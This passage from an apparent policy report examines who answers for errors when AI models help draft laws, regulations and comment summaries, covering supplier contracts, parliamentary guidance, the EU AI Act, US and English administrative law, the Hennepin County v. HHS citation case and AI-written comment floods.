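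This matters more in government than in business, because a tenant can't switch to a different housing act. Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, told the July panel that a company loses sales if it uses AI badly, but the public sector has no similar check, Government Executive reported.

A named office could still turn into the ritual that Thompson criticised, with an apology after each error and nothing more. To prevent this, the mandate could require the office to reply to complaints within 20 working days, and a parliamentary committee could be able to question Osei and reassign the task.

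### The case for each office

The simplest rule is that the adopting authority answers for everything it adopts. Only parliament can turn the draft into law, and voters can remove its members. Under this rule, someone is always accountable, however many contractors and models contributed to the text. The rule also stops politicians from blaming the software and gives them a reason to insist on proper checks.

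The main objection to holding members of parliament responsible for an error is that they can't read everything they vote on, and few voters will punish them for one clause in a housing bill. A legislature can partly meet this objection by refusing to vote on a bill without a completed trace table. Members would then answer for whether they had demanded a check, which they can control.

Others would make the drafter professionally responsible for the text. An engineer who signs a bridge design is responsible for the calculations even if software did them, and the drafter is also the expert closest to the work. Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for each decision, but they say this is possible only if people control the tool and verify its output. A drafter who has no time, no access to the assembly's record and no knowledge of housing law can't meaningfully answer for a clause,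 even after signing it.

Drafters also act on instructions, often in confidence, and a duty to defend the text in public could pull neutral lawyers into political arguments. It makes more sense for Hart to answer for legal quality to the head of the drafting office, and for the minister to defend the policy.

The convener is the natural body to answer for whether the bill reflects what the participants agreed. It made the promise to them, holds their contributions, and can ask them what they meant. But it usually loses control of the text when it hands over the recommendations, and its office may have closed by the time parliament votes. If the convener is a ministry, it also has a reason to describe its own bill as faithful. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Before the final vote, the convener could publish a list of where the bill departs from the agreed points, and answer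 for the list's accuracy. Independent auditors could check the list where the convener and the drafter belong to the same ministry.

The supplier knows the most about the model and can test it far more thoroughly than a ministry can, so there is a good case for making it answer for defects it hid or could have prevented. Victoria Collins, a British MP, argues that government and its industry partners, not individual members of the public, should identify and challenge harmful systems, according to Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be* (2026).

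Defects in a drafting model are hard to define, though. "May require" is ordinary legal English, and the model might produce it because the ministry gave a vague instruction. A supplier held responsible for the content of laws would also have a reason to seek control over that content, which it should not have. The supplier should therefore answer for how the tool performs and what it discloses about the tool, but not for the policy in the clause.

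### The case against using AI at all

Public Citizen, a US consumer-advocacy group, thinks the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking. Two of the reasons it gives in *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) directly concern who can answer for a rule.

One reason is that when a model assembles the evidence for a rule, a person has to verify every item it used and look for important items it missed. Skerry expects this to take longer than having experts do the work themselves. If so, an agency that saves time with AI has probably skipped some of the checking.

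Writing a rule also involves value judgements, such as how much clean air is worth when nobody can put a price on it, or whether an industry's conduct is wrong. Critics whom Skerry quotes say AI has no human experience or beliefs to draw on when it makes such judgements.

The argument about checking is persuasive for a file of several hundred scientific studies, but less so for a single clause, which Osei can compare with the recommendation in a minute. Skerry gives no measurements for either case, and drafts by people need checking too. The memo also likens LLMs to predictive text on a phone, which greatly understates what current models can do.

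The argument about values will last longer, because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. Even a model that never made a drafting mistake would have no authority to choose 14 days over 28. But this only means that people must choose the number, so Hart could still use a model to word the clause afterwards.

A complete ban would also prevent useful checks on human drafts, like the one that Ilves built for Estonia's bills. Staff who already use unapproved tools might carry on and hide it, which would leave no record for anyone to examine. Public Citizen accepts that agencies will probably go on using AI, and proposes safeguards for that case:

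- Agencies disclose which AI they used, when and how, with an explanation in plain language.
- They test each system before use, monitor it afterwards and keep unsafe ones out.
- People verify the output, and no decision is fully automatic.
- Agencies consult their staff and unions before introducing a system.
- The public has a complaints procedure and a human contact.
- Agencies publish reports that compare each system's results with human alternatives.

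The comparison reports would be especially valuable because they could show whether checking takes longer than drafting. Agencies could publish them before anyone settles the larger argument.

### Dividing the duties for the damp clause

Most of these positions are compatible if each office answers for a different thing. Who has to explain the damp clause depends on how its weak wording got there. The table lists five possibilities.

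| How the wording got in | Who introduced it | Who could have caught it | Who must explain it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote it and nobody noticed | Hart, by accepting the draft | Hart, Osei, or participants who saw the clause | Osei to the committee, and the minister to parliament | The ministry before the vote, parliament afterwards |
| The list of points said only "officials should act on damp promptly" | The convener's staff | Participants who confirmed the list | The convener to the participants and the committee | The convener before drafting, parliament after the vote |
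| The minister wanted a weaker rule | The minister | Osei, who should have recorded the instruction | The minister | The minister before the vote, parliament afterwards |
| The supplier switched to a version that it knew often weakened duties | The supplier | The supplier's testers, or Hart and Osei | The supplier to the ministry, and the minister to parliament | The supplier repairs the tool; parliament repairs the law |
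| A committee amended a sound clause | The member who proposed the amendment | The committee's lawyers | That member and those who voted for it | Parliament |

If the minister wanted the weaker rule, the wording is a policy choice, and it breaches the mandate only if the minister hid it or had promised not to make it. Without a record, this case looks the same as one in which nobody noticed the weaker wording. A minister could then blame the model for an unpopular change they had made, or have trouble proving that they hadn't made one.

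The person who introduced an error often can't correct it. Once the bill is law, Hart, the convener and the supplier can't change it by admitting their mistakes. That is a good reason for the adopting authority to keep a duty to the public in every case, even if it can then demand an explanation from someone else. The tenant should also have to contact only one office, because a tenant has no way of knowing whether the error began with a summary, a software update or a minister. Osei's office can receive the complaint and work out which row of the table applies.

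### What a signature should mean

Osei's approval is worth something only if Osei could have withheld it. Osei therefore needs enough time to read the clauses, knowledge of the subject, access to the agreed points and successive drafts, and the power to stop the bill or send it back. If the ministry can't provide these, the honest course is for Osei to refuse to sign and for the minister to proceed openly without the approval.

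A bare signature hides whether any of these conditions held. A short statement is more informative:

> I compared all 52 clauses with the assembly's 40 points over two working days. Four points are missing and six are altered. The table gives the reasons I received. I am not an expert in tribunal procedure, so Lind checked clause 31. I do not approve clause 47.

A committee could question Osei about every sentence of this statement. It could also spot a problem if Osei signed five such statements in the same two days.

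Rey reports that Mark Egge, a self-described "AI evangelist" who spoke at the US state legislatures' 2026 summit, argued that blanket requirements for human review are becoming outdated and that the amount of review should depend on the stakes. That is sensible for meeting summaries and letters. With legislation, somebody first has to recognise the stakes, and clause 47 looked routine. The stop list of clause types avoids this problem, and an office could then spend less effort on reviewing other clauses.

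The framework of the POPVOX Foundation, a US non-profit that works with legislatures, instead reserves some tasks permanently for humans. According to Rey, these are voting, signing and authenticating the official record, while AI can do more of the drafting where the stakes allow. This protects the formal act of approval, but a person can sign a bill without reading it, so the conditions for a meaningful signature are still necessary.

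### What to put in the supplier's contract

A tenant has no contract with the supplier, so the ministry has to secure whatever information the tenant or a parliamentary committee may need later. The Administrative Conference of the United States, or ACUS, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, tells them not to sign contracts for proprietary AI unless people inside and outside the agency will have adequate access to information about it. For legal drafting, the contract could turn that general advice into specific duties:

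- Identify the exact version of the model, give notice before changing it, and keep the old version available until the bill passes.
- Disclose known faults and test results that bear on drafting, such as how often the model changes "must" to "may".
- Preserve instructions and outputs, and release them to the ministry, auditors and courts.
- Keep confidential drafts out of training data.
- Report faults discovered later, with the dates and versions affected.
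- Pay for a new check of the affected clauses, and send someone to answer a committee's questions.

Reporting faults discovered later resembles a product recall. Suppose the supplier discovers in June that one version of its system weakened about 3% of the duties it drafted, and the ministry used that version for 400 duties now in force. About 12 of them probably need correction. If the ministry recorded which version drafted each clause, it can check just those 400. Otherwise it has to check every law it drafted in that period.

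Governments may struggle to get such terms from large suppliers. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights campaign, cites about 1,500 public-sector AI contracts in the UK, worth a reported £3.35 billion, and warns that departments risk getting locked in to a few mostly American companies. A ministry that can't easily switch suppliers has little bargaining power, so it should ask for these terms before it builds its drafting work around one product.

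Legislation could also change suppliers' legal obligations. VentureBeat (2025) describes the RISE Act, a US Senate bill from Cynthia Lummis that would shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models' training and specifications. Professionals such as lawyers would remain responsible for the advice they give with AI's help. Hart could reasonably accept these terms if the published information covered drafting errors, including how often the model weakens a duty. A general account of the training data would not show this.

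### What parliaments' guidance and policies require

The international guidance for parliaments is voluntary. The IPU's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) cover strategy, risk and governance, and come with use cases that include bill drafting and amendments. In its summary of principles, the IPU calls for AI to support human decisions without replacing them, and for ["clear responsibility structures"]. An IPU checklist for parliaments includes keeping human oversight of AI-assisted lawmaking and setting rules for disclosing AI use in legislative processes. Each parliament still has to decide who is responsible.

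The Inter-Parliamentary Union's guidance distinguishes three kinds of human oversight by how much autonomy they give the system. A human "in the loop" can intervene in each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when necessary, and humans "in command" oversee its wider social and legal effects and decide whether to use it. Legal drafting needs someone in the loop for every clause, while sorting comments might need only a monitor who checks samples. Somebody in command would have to answer for choosing the level of oversight.

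In April 2026 an IPU committee adopted the motion *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), which calls on parliaments to give AI urgent and sustained attention. The motion builds on an October 2024 resolution, and neither has the force of law in any country.

Legislatures' own policies are more specific but not always effective. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that US House guidance forbids staff to use AI to finalise legislation, make personnel decisions or create deepfakes, or to enter sensitive information about constituents into AI tools. Penalties can in theory include dismissal, fines and prison. But nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone the House or Senate had disciplined, and most staff said they didn't know the rules. Detection depends largely on people reporting their colleagues or themselves.

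The ban on finalising legislation also has a loophole. A model may help write a bill as long as a person handles it last, so an aide who corrected one comma in the damp clause could claim to have complied. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has a stricter policy that bars staff from using AI to generate final products, requires them to take training, and includes unannounced spot checks. According to Rey, Mauritius' National Assembly put its governance framework in place before it deployed any AI, so staff at least have rules to learn before they form habits.

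### What US agencies must disclose

ACUS adopted its statement on agencies' use of AI in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. It warns that if staff rely on a system without thinking, practical authority can move from the responsible official to the system's designer. Agencies should therefore ensure that officials have "the knowledge and power to be accountable". The Regulatory Review's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies* (2021) explains that the committee behind the statement deliberately avoided saying which uses are right or wrong, because such advice would soon be out of date. That choice has kept the statement relevant, but it also means the statement does not specify whether a model may draft a clause.

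Authority can also move to whoever writes the model's instructions. Government Executive reported that in 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to end, and told it to answer in under 120 characters. Whoever wrote that question shaped the decisions, and the public learned about it only through a lawsuit.

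Advice on human contractors offers a closer precedent for disclosure. Rachel Augustine Potter, who studied contractors for ACUS, told Federal News Network that they sometimes write the first draft of a proposed rule, including the legal text and the preamble. ACUS's *Contractors in Rulemaking* recommends that an agency generally disclose a contractor's role and identity when the work comes close to a core government function. Drafting with Gemini or Claude seems to deserve at least the same disclosure, because a committee can ask a contractor why it chose a word but can't get a reliable explanation from a model.

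In June 2026 ACUS missed an opportunity to extend this advice. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) includes new guidance on preambles, which tells agencies to explain their legal authority, the alternatives they considered, their replies to significant comments, and any change of policy. The guidance refers to earlier advice on contractors but doesn't discuss AI drafting. Its list would still be a good way to test whether the official who signs a rule really decided on it, because an official who can't explain the alternatives without asking the model has not really made the decision.

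Federal law already requires agencies to keep public inventories of their AI uses, under a 2022 act that Skerry describes. An inventory can reveal that a department uses a drafting tool without identifying the rules or clauses it drafted. Bills in Congress on AI and regulation have mostly promoted its use:

- H.R. 7226 would have AI look for redundant and outdated regulations, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026). Blake Moore introduced it in January 2026, and it was still in committee in July, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 7226 (119th)* (2026) records.
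- A similar Senate bill dates from March 2025, and AIP's *Leveraging AI to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after its introduction.
- H.R. 67 would expand reviews of existing rules and let agencies use AI to assess mass comments. Public Citizen opposes it, Skerry writes, because it encourages agencies to weaken rules.

An earlier bill would have required disclosure, but only to people who interact with an automated system or are subject to its decisions. It would also have let them appeal to a human, according to Senator James Lankford's *Lankford Wants Transparency When the Federal Government Uses AI*. The bill might have helped a tenant whose benefit claim a machine refused, but the tenant still wouldn't have learned who drafted the damp clause, because a general rule isn't a decision about one person.

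Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has decided to require more of the public than these bills would require of rule-writers. Its guidance, *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026), was published in August 2026 to apply from 20 October. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case must disclose when and how they used it, and check that the document is correct and relevant. A drafting office could adopt both duties almost unchanged. Its disclosure should go clause by clause, for example "a model wrote the first draft of clauses 9 to 14, and Hart rewrote clause 9", because readers will learn very little from a bare "AI-assisted" label once nearly every document carries one.

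### Whether the EU AI Act covers legislative drafting

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these by purpose, and legislative drafting is not among them. The nearest entries cover AI that helps judicial authorities interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. Neither entry covers a ministry using AI to draft a housing bill. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, but this would not add drafting to the list.

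Under the act, an AI system that decides who qualifies for an essential public benefit is generally high-risk, while a system that drafts the conditions for the benefit is not, although a mistake in the conditions could affect every claimant. The lawmakers who wrote the act were mainly concerned with systems that affect identifiable people directly, and may have expected parliaments to catch errors in legislation. That expectation is reasonable only if someone in parliament has the time and the record needed to catch them.

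Article 50 of the act comes closer. It requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, and the 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. An explanatory note on the damp bill could well qualify. But the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. If Osei reviewed the note and the ministry took that responsibility, it would not have to mention the model. The exemption is good in that it encourages human review, but a drafting office should disclose the model anyway, so that a committee knows to ask Osei how the review was done.

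## Correcting a faulty rule: courts, legislatures and information requests

Osei can explain the damp clause to the tenant but can't change it. Once parliament has passed the clause, only parliament can replace it, and a court will normally apply it as written. If the same words were in a regulation, the ministry could amend them itself, and in many countries a judge could strike them down because the ministry had decided badly. So anyone who finds an error needs to know whether it is in an act of parliament or a regulation.

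### Why courts treat statutes and regulations differently

Courts in many countries can strike down a statute whose content breaches the constitution, but they rarely examine how the legislature wrote it. In 2006 a clerk's mistake led the two houses of the US Congress to vote on different versions of a budget bill. One version had Medicare pay rent on certain medical equipment for 13 months, and the other for 36. The president signed the 13-month version. Public Citizen sued, because the Constitution requires both houses to pass the same bill. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2007 because the presiding officers of both houses had signed the text as passed, and under a rule from 1892 courts accept those signatures as proof of passage. Courts that follow this rule are very unlikely to examine whether an AI model chose a number in a bill.

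The usual justification is that legislators may vote for any reason, including one they never state, and voters can remove them. South Africa is an exception because its constitution requires parliament to involve the public in making laws. In 2006 its Constitutional Court struck down two health statutes because one house had not done enough to involve the public, and gave parliament 18 months to try again. Parliament must give people a reasonable chance to be heard, but it does not have to follow what they say.

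Officials who write regulations are unelected and get their authority from a statute, so courts ask more of them. In ordinary US rulemaking, federal law requires an agency to consider the public's submissions and then publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose (quoted in Student Defense's *Complaint*, 2025). Courts have read this law as also requiring agencies to answer significant comments.

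### The State Farm test

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained those words in a 1983 case brought partly by the insurer State Farm. The government had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, reasoning that most carmakers would choose belts and many drivers would detach them. The Court found that officials had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

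The decision listed four kinds of failure. Each could occur if an agency used AI to draft something like the damp rule:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The agency relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider | A model adds an exception for unprofitable landlords, which the statute does not mention |
| It entirely ignored an important part of the problem | A summary drops the comments about tenants who have to move out during repairs |
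| Its explanation contradicts the evidence | The preamble cites a study that found the opposite, or that does not exist |
| Its explanation is too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise | The preamble says that cutting the deadline from 28 days to 14 gives landlords more time |

Judges may not replace the agency's policy with one they prefer. An agency that considered the evidence and explained its choice can win even if the judge thinks the choice unwise, whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft. But the agency must have given its reasons when it made the decision, and a good justification worked out after a lawsuit is filed comes too late. This is a strong practical argument for recording reasons in a trace table as the work goes on.

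### Hennepin County v. HHS

In August 2026 a federal judge had to deal with apparently false citations in a document that set conditions for public money. Judge Christopher Cooper explains in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that since 2010 Congress has funded local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to developing and testing new approaches. For 2026 Congress provided $101 million for these grants and a separate $35 million for programmes that teach only abstinence.

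The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wanted to take the main programme in a different direction. It issued a policy notice in July 2025, but another judge set the notice aside that October as vague and unexplained. On 23 June 2026 HHS invited applications for new grants, with some of the same conditions and several new ones. Recipients had to:

- include abstinence education
- teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body works in a state of health
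- inform teenagers about health risks of contraception
- let parents withdraw their children from particular content
- align with HHS priorities, which opposed content that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors

HHS also shortened the grants for proven programmes from five years to two, and gave bonus points to applicants who had never held a grant. Three days later it ended nearly all the existing grants, which still had two years to run. Hennepin County in Minnesota sued in July, together with King County in Washington State, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and SIECUS, a non-profit that promotes sex education.

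HHS cited seven articles in its material on body literacy. A declaration for the plaintiffs reported that five of them did not exist as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The faulty citations damaged HHS's case because it had little other evidence. HHS itself had noted a "near absence" of teaching standards for body literacy, and there was no proven programme to copy.

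Most of the 61-page opinion concerns other faults. HHS had not defined "normalization", so Hennepin County could only guess why its curriculum had failed. HHS had also made abstinence education compulsory, even though Congress had funded that approach separately, and had not addressed evidence that teaching abstinence alone generally doesn't work. It had changed course without acknowledging or explaining it. At the hearing, the government's lawyers said that not every part of a programme had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought this might be sensible, but it came from the lawyers and contradicted what HHS had published. An agency that finds after being sued that a model wrote a requirement too broadly would have the same difficulty if its lawyers tried to narrow it in court, and would do better to issue a corrected text.

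On 19 August Cooper found that the plaintiffs were likely to win their arbitrary-and-capricious claim. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars HHS from implementing the new policy until a final ruling. But Cooper declined to restore the grants that HHS had ended, because they might count as contracts, and the Court of Federal Claims hears most large contract claims against the federal government. SIECUS held no grant, so it could probably avoid that obstacle, but Cooper was not convinced that it faced irreparable harm, which a preliminary injunction requires.

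The title of HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) is therefore misleading, since the existing grants stayed cancelled. The case is also a limited precedent for rules drafted with AI:

- The documents were invitations to apply for grants, which federal law exempts from the ordinary comment procedure.
- Cooper inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors, and nobody established how HHS had produced the citations.
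- The ruling is preliminary, and the government offered little defence of the policy's merits.
- The plaintiffs would probably have won without the false citations, because the other faults were more than enough.

The case does show that opponents can find invented sources quickly. They had eight weeks between the publication of the conditions and the ruling.

The plaintiffs' victory may have had little practical effect. Cooper had wanted to preserve their chance to compete for the programme's money, but that chance is of little use if most of the money has gone. *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (NPR, 2026) reported that most of it was still unspent days before the fiscal year ended on 30 September. *$86m in teen pregnancy prevention funds diverted to Trump-linked contractor* (Simmons-Duffin and Simon, 2026) then reported that $86 million meant for local programmes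 was going to a single company. Hennepin County's lawyers allege that the award was illegal and that officials made it out of public view and with unusual haste (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*). No court appears to have ruled on this allegation by early December.

### When an AI summary misses a comment

HHS did not have to collect comments on its grant conditions, but agencies must do so in ordinary rulemaking, and some now use AI to process them. Lee reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to sort commenters into supporters, opponents and neutrals. The Transportation Department plans to draft rules with Gemini, including the preambles in which it answers commenters. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, has suggested using AI to summarise comments, according to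 Democracy Forward, a legal non-profit that opposes the administration's deregulation.

Lee presented this kind of work as a new legal risk for agencies, and some former officials are also wary. Bridget Dooling, a law professor who used to review regulations at the White House, told ProPublica that a tool can produce many words that don't add up to a good government decision. Mike Horton, formerly the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer, likened the department's plan to giving the work to a high-school intern. Horton's comparison underrates current models, but Dooling's point holds however good they become. Judges review whether the agency reasoned properly, and fluent text can hide its failure to do so.

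Suppose an agency plans to require a new water filter and uses a model to summarise 50,000 comments. One engineer explains that the filter releases lead when the water is acidic, as it is in many private wells. The model files this under "concerns about cost", and the agency issues the rule without mentioning lead. A challenger would have to show four things:

1. Somebody made the point during the comment period, clearly enough for the agency to notice it.
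2. The comment was significant, meaning that, if true, it would call for a change or cast doubt on the agency's reasoning.
3. The agency never answered it, even as part of a reply to a group of similar comments.
4. The omission mattered. The agency can win by showing that an answer would have made no difference, for example because the rule already excludes wells.

The challenger also needs standing, which means a personal stake in the case. Cooper quotes the Supreme Court's short version of the test, "What's it to you?" A well owner who has to install the filter has a good answer, but the engineer might not.

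None of this requires proof that the agency used AI. A judge can compare the comment with the agency's published response and see that the agency did not mention lead. The model's high overall accuracy would not be a defence either, because one good objection can count for more than thousands of form letters.

A court can put a rule on hold over a single point. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to pause an Environmental Protection Agency air-pollution plan for 23 states, because the agency had not adequately explained why the same requirements would still make sense if some states dropped out. The dissenters doubted that any commenter had clearly raised this objection. A model could easily miss such an objection, since even the justices disagreed about whether it was in the comments.

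Proving that no person read most of the comments would help a challenger much less than pointing to a specific comment that went unanswered. The Supreme Court accepted in 1936 that the official who decides may rely on competent subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence, and judges rarely let challengers question officials about how they reached a decision. Whether a language model counts as a competent subordinate seems to be an open question, but a challenger with a specific unanswered comment doesn't need to settle it.

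If the challenger wins, the court can cancel the rule or send it back to the agency for a better explanation. Sometimes a judge leaves the rule in force while the agency repairs it, particularly if cancelling it would cause disruption.

### Lawsuits to find out what agencies did

People can use the Freedom of Information Act to request records on how agencies use AI to handle public comments. Agencies generally have 20 working days to respond, and requesters can sue if they don't. Student Defense, which represents students, sued the Education Department on 2 October 2025 over records about its alleged use of AI to review and answer public comments (Student Defense, 2025). It sued again on 4 June 2026, saying the department had not responded to five further requests, about rulemaking and the office that handles complaints on federal student aid (Student Defense, 2026).

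FedScoop reported that Democracy Forward's first suit named the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Office of Management and Budget and the housing department. Democracy Forward says its second suit, against the housing and State departments, concerns AI in several areas, including rewriting and repealing regulations.

None of these suits appears to have produced a published ruling by early December 2026, but requests do sometimes work. Democracy Forward used records from another request, together with public reports, to conclude that the General Services Administration had taken a central role in the deregulation effort and had given agencies a set of AI tools to try. The group also identified SweetREX, a program that affiliates of the Department of Government Efficiency developed to speed up the review of regulations. A commenter who knows which tools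 exist still can't tell whether one of them misread a particular letter.

Even a requester who wins may not receive the most useful documents. The act lets agencies withhold internal discussions that preceded a decision, and an agency could argue that this exemption covers the draft summaries and its instructions to the model. A formal policy on how staff must use the tool would be harder to withhold.

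Someone who suspects that an agency missed their comment can look up the comment in the public docket and search the final preamble for a reply, which is quicker than suing for records. These lawsuits are better suited to finding patterns across many comments, such as a model that regularly marks critical supporters as neutral.

### Conscientious consideration in English law

Under English law, public bodies have no general duty to consult, although a statute, a promise or an established practice can create one. A body that consults must do so properly, even if it didn't have to consult. A barrister, Stephen Sedley, proposed four requirements in a 1985 case about school closures, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously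 take their responses into account before deciding.

A minister must consider consultation responses conscientiously but need not change anything as a result. In 2018 the High Court ruled against the London mayor's policing office over the closure of Wimbledon police station because the office had not properly considered a point in one resident's response. A minister who relied on a summary could fail this requirement if it left out such a point, even if it covered the common themes well.

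The decision-maker does not have to read every reply. In a 2005 case about a ban on a herbal remedy, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers can work from officials' briefings, as long as the briefings include everything the law requires the minister to consider. An AI summary with good human checks could probably serve the same purpose. If someone challenged the British government's use of Consult on the water review, a judge would care more about whether the checks were likely to find an unusual but important objection, and whether that objection reached the decision-maker, than about how long the experts spent checking.

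No English court seems to have ruled yet on an AI summary of public responses. A minister who relied on such a summary would be in a stronger position if officials had read the responses that were hard for the tool to classify, attached the main objections in the writers' own words, and told the minister how they had made the summary.

American commenters have a stronger right to a published answer than English ones, which makes an omission easier to prove. English law has no equally general duty to answer each significant point, but a public body facing a legal challenge must tell the court candidly how it reached its decision, which could reveal the model's role without a separate dispute over records. But English judges must normally refuse a remedy if the result would very likely have been much the same anyway. Challengers in England must also act promptly, and in most cases no later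 than three months after the decision, so a body that reveals its use of AI a year later may face little risk of a challenge.

### Correcting a statute

Judges themselves can correct a few mistakes in statutes. In 2005 the US Congress let parties appeal certain class action rulings if they applied "not less than" seven days after the order. Read literally, this made parties wait a week and set no deadline after that. A federal appeals court decided in 2006 that Congress must have meant "not more than", and Congress corrected the wording in 2009.

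English judges can also add, remove or replace words, under a test that the House of Lords set out in 2000. The judge must be sure what the provision was meant to do, that the drafter and parliament accidentally failed to achieve this, and what parliament would have written instead, in substance if not word for word.

The damp clause would almost certainly fail this test. Its wording makes sense and is ordinary in housing law, so a judge could not be sure that it was a mistake. The assembly's recommendation shows what the assembly wanted, but parliament may have wanted something else. The explanatory note's statement that landlords have 14 days is better evidence of parliament's intention, but English judges use such notes mainly to understand a law's context and won't let a note override clear wording. Most errors that judges can repair are therefore obvious from the text.

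Legislatures can correct any error, but they may take a long time. In December 2017 the US Congress meant to let shops and restaurants deduct the cost of interior improvements quickly. The drafters left out the line that set a 15-year period, so a default of 39 years applied. The committee report had described the 15-year period, but tax officials followed the statute. Hardly anyone defended the error, yet Congress took more than two years to fix it, supplying the missing words in March 2020 and backdating them to the start of 2018.

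Backdating a correction works well for a tax refund because only the treasury loses money. It is much less fair to tell a landlord in October that failing to repair a wall in March was illegal after all. Parliament would probably correct the damp clause only for the future, as Estonia's parliament did with its casino tax. That would help the next tenant but might not help the one who had the wet wall.

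A correction can also hide a change of policy. If the ministry presents "must repair within 14 days" as a technical amendment, landlords can fairly object that it gives them a new duty. US agencies may skip public comment for minor corrections, but calling a change a correction isn't enough. In 2001 an appeals court struck down a change to a toxic chemicals rule that the Environmental Protection Agency had presented as a technical correction and made without public comment. Parliament should hold a short debate on the damp clause, with the original recommendation in front of it.

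If a rule has many errors, repeal may be better than a series of patches. Parliament can repeal a statute for any reason, but a US agency has to justify repealing a regulation much as it would justify adopting one. The State Farm case was about such a repeal. Repeal also removes the parts that worked, so if only the damp clause is wrong, amending it would protect tenants better than starting again.

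### What participants can do if their output was only advice

The tenant might sue under the damp rule if it were a regulation, but the members of the assembly that proposed it would have a much harder time suing. If their output was only advice, a drafter who misstated it broke no rule that a court would enforce on their behalf. In the United States, they would probably also lack standing unless the clause affected them personally. Being disappointed, or thinking that the government misrepresented them, is not normally enough to give them standing.

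A promise could improve the members' position slightly. English judges can hold a public body to a clear promise about how it will make a decision, such as a promise to consult the members again before issuing a regulation, but they are very reluctant to do so when the promise concerns a bill. In 2008 a campaigner tried to enforce what he saw as the government's promise of a referendum on a European treaty. The High Court found no such promise, and added that even if there had been one, whether to introduce the necessary bill was a political matter. Members who had received a promise like "without filter" would face the same obstacle in an English court.

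If the members responded to a formal consultation, they can challenge a regulation on the same grounds as any other respondent, for example that the ministry never conscientiously considered their recommendation. A successful challenge could force the ministry to reconsider, but it would not force it to adopt 14 days.

If the rule is a statute, the participants' realistic remedies are political. They can publish their recommendation beside the clause, ask a committee to question the minister, and find a member of parliament to propose an amendment. These steps will be more effective if the convener has promised to call participants back after the rule takes effect and to pay for a lawyer who works for them. A government may still ignore them, but only after they have explained in public what they agreed.

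## Preventing capture of the drafting

Most people who make a drafting mistake want to correct it once someone points it out. But a company that profits from a clause will defend it, so capture is easier to prevent while the text is still a draft. An interested party can try to gain control of the drafting through the public's comments, the convener, the AI supplier or the legal text itself.

### Floods of comments

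Anyone who sends enough comments under enough names can make a small group look like a large part of the public. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

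Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* reports that an industry campaign produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments and a 19-year-old college student produced another 7.7 million. The industry's contractors received more than $4 million, or roughly 50 cents per fake comment. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), the attorney general found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud. A sponsor can pay for public support by volume without asking how the contractor obtains it.

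The fakes probably didn't decide the outcome, because the commission's chair already favoured repeal, but they made it very hard to tell what the public thought. Producing them didn't require a language model. Officials can find identical letters with a simple search, but a model makes it very easy to word each one differently.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 recent surges in requests to governments that officials or reputable sources had linked to AI. They include surges of comments on environmental assessments in Germany, local plans in the UK and energy strategy in Japan, where authorities blocked some submissions by IP address. In almost all 84 cases, people had a model write the text and submitted it themselves. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT's release. They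 think most senders acted in good faith, so a wave of AI-written comments is not in itself an attempt at capture.

The facts are less clear in the case of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air regulator for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have shifted sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten. A consultant had organised the email campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The consultant, a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the local gas utility's parent company, did not say who had paid for the campaign.

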